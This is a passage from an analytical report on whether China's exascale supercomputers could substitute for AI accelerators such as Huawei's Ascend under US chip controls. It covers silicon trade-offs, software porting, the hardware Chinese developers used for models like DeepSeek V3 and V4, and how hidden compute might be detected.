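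A factory that makes supercomputer processors could use much of the same equipment to make AI accelerators. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend chips (Fortune, 2026) and is also the most likely maker of the LX2's dies. If SMIC did make them, every wafer used for LineShine was one that Huawei couldn't use for Ascends.

Huawei's Ascend 910C has two large dies, 128 GB of HBM and a 16-bit peak usually put at about 0.8 PFLOPS. This allows a rough comparison at the same total speed:

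| For a 16-bit peak of 10.9 EFLOPS | LX2 processors | Ascend 910C cards |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 45,360 | About 13,600 |
| Processor dies | 90,720 | About 27,000 |
| Fast memory | 1.45 million GB | About 1.7 million GB |

The 910C needs fewer than a third as many dies as the LX2. The LX2's die area isn't public, so the difference in wafers could be larger or smaller. For AI alone, LineShine looks like a waste of silicon unless its dies are much smaller than Huawei's.

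The LX2 does, however, get slightly more 16-bit speed out of each gigabyte of memory than the 910C does. Producing its memory may not even compete with producing HBM for accelerators. Cozma reports that each LX2 has eight 4 GB stacks, while an H100's stacks hold 16 GB each. LineShine needed almost 363,000 of the 4 GB stacks. If a Chinese company made them, it can already produce fast memory in quantity, though these stacks would be too small for an accelerator that needs 64 GB or more.

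China would need about 26 million of Sunway's SW26010-Pro processors to match Colossus 2, an impractical number, because each one does so little computation. The processors probably come from an older 14-nanometre process, and they use no HBM, so they are easier to make than newer chips and need less of the scarcest supplies.

A system built from Ascend accelerators would need far fewer chips, but matching Colossus 2's peak performance would still take about 1.8 million 910Cs. These would contain 3.6 million dies and over 230 million GB of HBM, 160 times as much fast memory as LineShine has. Chinese factories would have to produce more logic chips and HBM to build at that scale, and the US controls on foreign-made chips, memory and factory tools are meant to limit such a buildup.

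China probably lost little AI capacity by building the exascale machines. LineShine and CNIS have a combined 16-bit peak of 32 EFLOPS, while officially reported national capacity grew by about 1,400 EFLOPS in the year to June 2026. Even if the same supplies had yielded three times as much AI performance, the difference would have been under 5% of that growth. Diverting supplies would matter much more if China tried to build dozens of LineShines for AI.

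### Software and scientific users

BaGuaLu and Janus found that porting the software takes a lot of work. Much of that work is useful on only one kind of chip. Developers who choose such a machine also lose months while their competitors are training models.

Supporters can reply that a team has to write the basic operations only once and later users can build on them. AI coding tools should also reduce the work of porting, and Sugon's partners already use one to translate CUDA code. The argument is weaker for Sunway, because public documentation is scarce and BAAI did not release its WuDao code. It is stronger for CNIS, whose accelerators run software compatible with AMD's. Zhou and colleagues gained less from tuning on CNIS than on LineShine, which suggests that standard software already suited the CNIS accelerators better than it suited LineShine.

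Scientists still account for most of the work on Tianhe, and they also need the computing time. Using the whole machine for a month on a single model would take about 8% of its computing time for the year, and nine months of development work would leave little for anyone else.

The government could give AI priority, but the machine would do AI work at moderate efficiency, and the government would lose much of the weather forecasting, engineering and materials research it built the machine for. Even BaGuaLu's team could use only half of its machine for the training test.

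### Where Chinese developers train their models

The documented choices of China's leading developers in 2025 and 2026 were Nvidia GPUs and Chinese AI accelerators. This suggests that supercomputers are not a good substitute for AI chips, since developers would otherwise have an obvious reason to use them.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware. It also used Nvidia chips for its R1 model. Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 lists H800s as well. The Information reported in September 2025 that Alibaba had started training smaller models on chips it designed but still relied on Nvidia chips for its most advanced models. Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips.

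Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, released in April 2026. The model comes in a 1.6-trillion-parameter version, V4-Pro, and a smaller one, Flash. Fortune reports that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors for training, and Tom's Hardware writes that the model "sidesteps that supply chain entirely". The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reports only that Huawei said its chips did part of the training for Flash, and that DeepSeek didn't specify whether it had also used Nvidia's. Before the release, an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, but Reuters couldn't find out how the official knew this.

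The narrower version is the most credible, because Huawei had a strong incentive to announce any larger role. Quartz (2026) also concludes that the split between Huawei and Nvidia is unknown. The South China Morning Post, reporting on how Huawei adapted its chips to run V4, writes that the most advanced Chinese models still depend on American chips for training.

Developers' interest in imports is consistent with this. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so a single US licence for 100,000 H200s covers chips with more than twice the combined 16-bit peak speed of the four scientific supercomputers. Developers can train remotely on the chips that must stay abroad.

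None of these accounts places a leading model's training at a national supercomputing centre, with the possible exception of Sugon's unnamed customers. Leading developers may prefer Nvidia simply because their engineers know the software, so their choices don't prove that supercomputers can't train such models. But developers short of computing power have strong reasons to look for alternatives, and the ones they have publicly adopted are AI accelerators.

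### AI accelerators in state centres

A state centre full of Ascend or Hygon accelerators is a much better candidate for getting around the chip controls than a Sunway machine. *Pangu Ultra MoE* concludes that the Ascend system can handle every stage of training a leading language model.

At the speed Huawei reported for that model, its 6,000-chip cluster would take about 117 days to train on the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3. According to Quartz, DeepSeek trained V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens, which would take the same cluster more than eight months. A larger cluster could do it faster. Ascends clearly work for training, so the remaining constraint is how many a developer can get.

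More recently, a group including Huawei adjusted all the parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The article traces the report to the Shenzhen city government. In post-training, developers refine a model that has already learnt from a large body of general text. Post-training a model of this size is a demanding test of memory and communication, but it usually takes far less computation than the initial training.

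State ownership doesn't add to the supply of accelerators. An Ascend chip in a city's computing centre is one that Huawei, Alibaba or DeepSeek can't install elsewhere. Public centres can help by giving universities and small companies access, or by buying chips that private customers don't yet trust. They can also make the shortage worse by spreading chips over many sites that are too small for a large training run.

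Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* estimates that the private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, because private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and public capacity by a factor of 1.8. In China the distinction between public and private is less clear, since state-owned companies run many clusters and local governments subsidise private ones. Chinese accelerators offer a partial way around the controls, but companies such as Huawei have pursued this further than the supercomputing centres have.

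### What outsiders may be missing

China discloses much less about its machines than it used to. Cozma notes that the New Generation Sunway and CNIS are still missing from the TOP500 list. But their absence is weak evidence about AI capacity, because the giant American AI clusters, such as Colossus 2 with over 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, don't take part either.

Epoch AI withholds the names of Chinese systems in its cluster database and rounds their specifications, so outsiders can't easily check individual entries. Its data centre estimates rely on satellite images, permits and knowledge of how such sites are built. These methods suit huge new sites with visible power and cooling equipment, but could easily miss a machine the size of CNIS inside an existing research campus.

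A secret machine large enough to change the comparison would be harder to hide. At LineShine's efficiency, a machine equal to 500,000 H100s would draw 1.9 gigawatts, and even at Colossus 2's efficiency it would need over 400 megawatts. Factories would also have to make hundreds of thousands of accelerators or millions of weaker processors for it. Several smaller secret machines are more plausible, but a developer would have trouble combining them for one training run.

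Secret use of known machines is harder to rule out. DeepSeek didn't disclose all the hardware behind V4, and a company that trained a model at a sanctioned centre might keep quiet to protect its access to American technology. But Huawei and Sugon publicise their training results because they want to sell hardware, and the Sunway and Tianhe researchers have published results far less impressive than a finished large model would be.

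A military or intelligence user might also accept drawbacks that a company would not. An exascale machine could train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size in a month or two if the software worked well. But such a user could usually get a better result with less effort by adapting one of the open models Chinese companies already publish.
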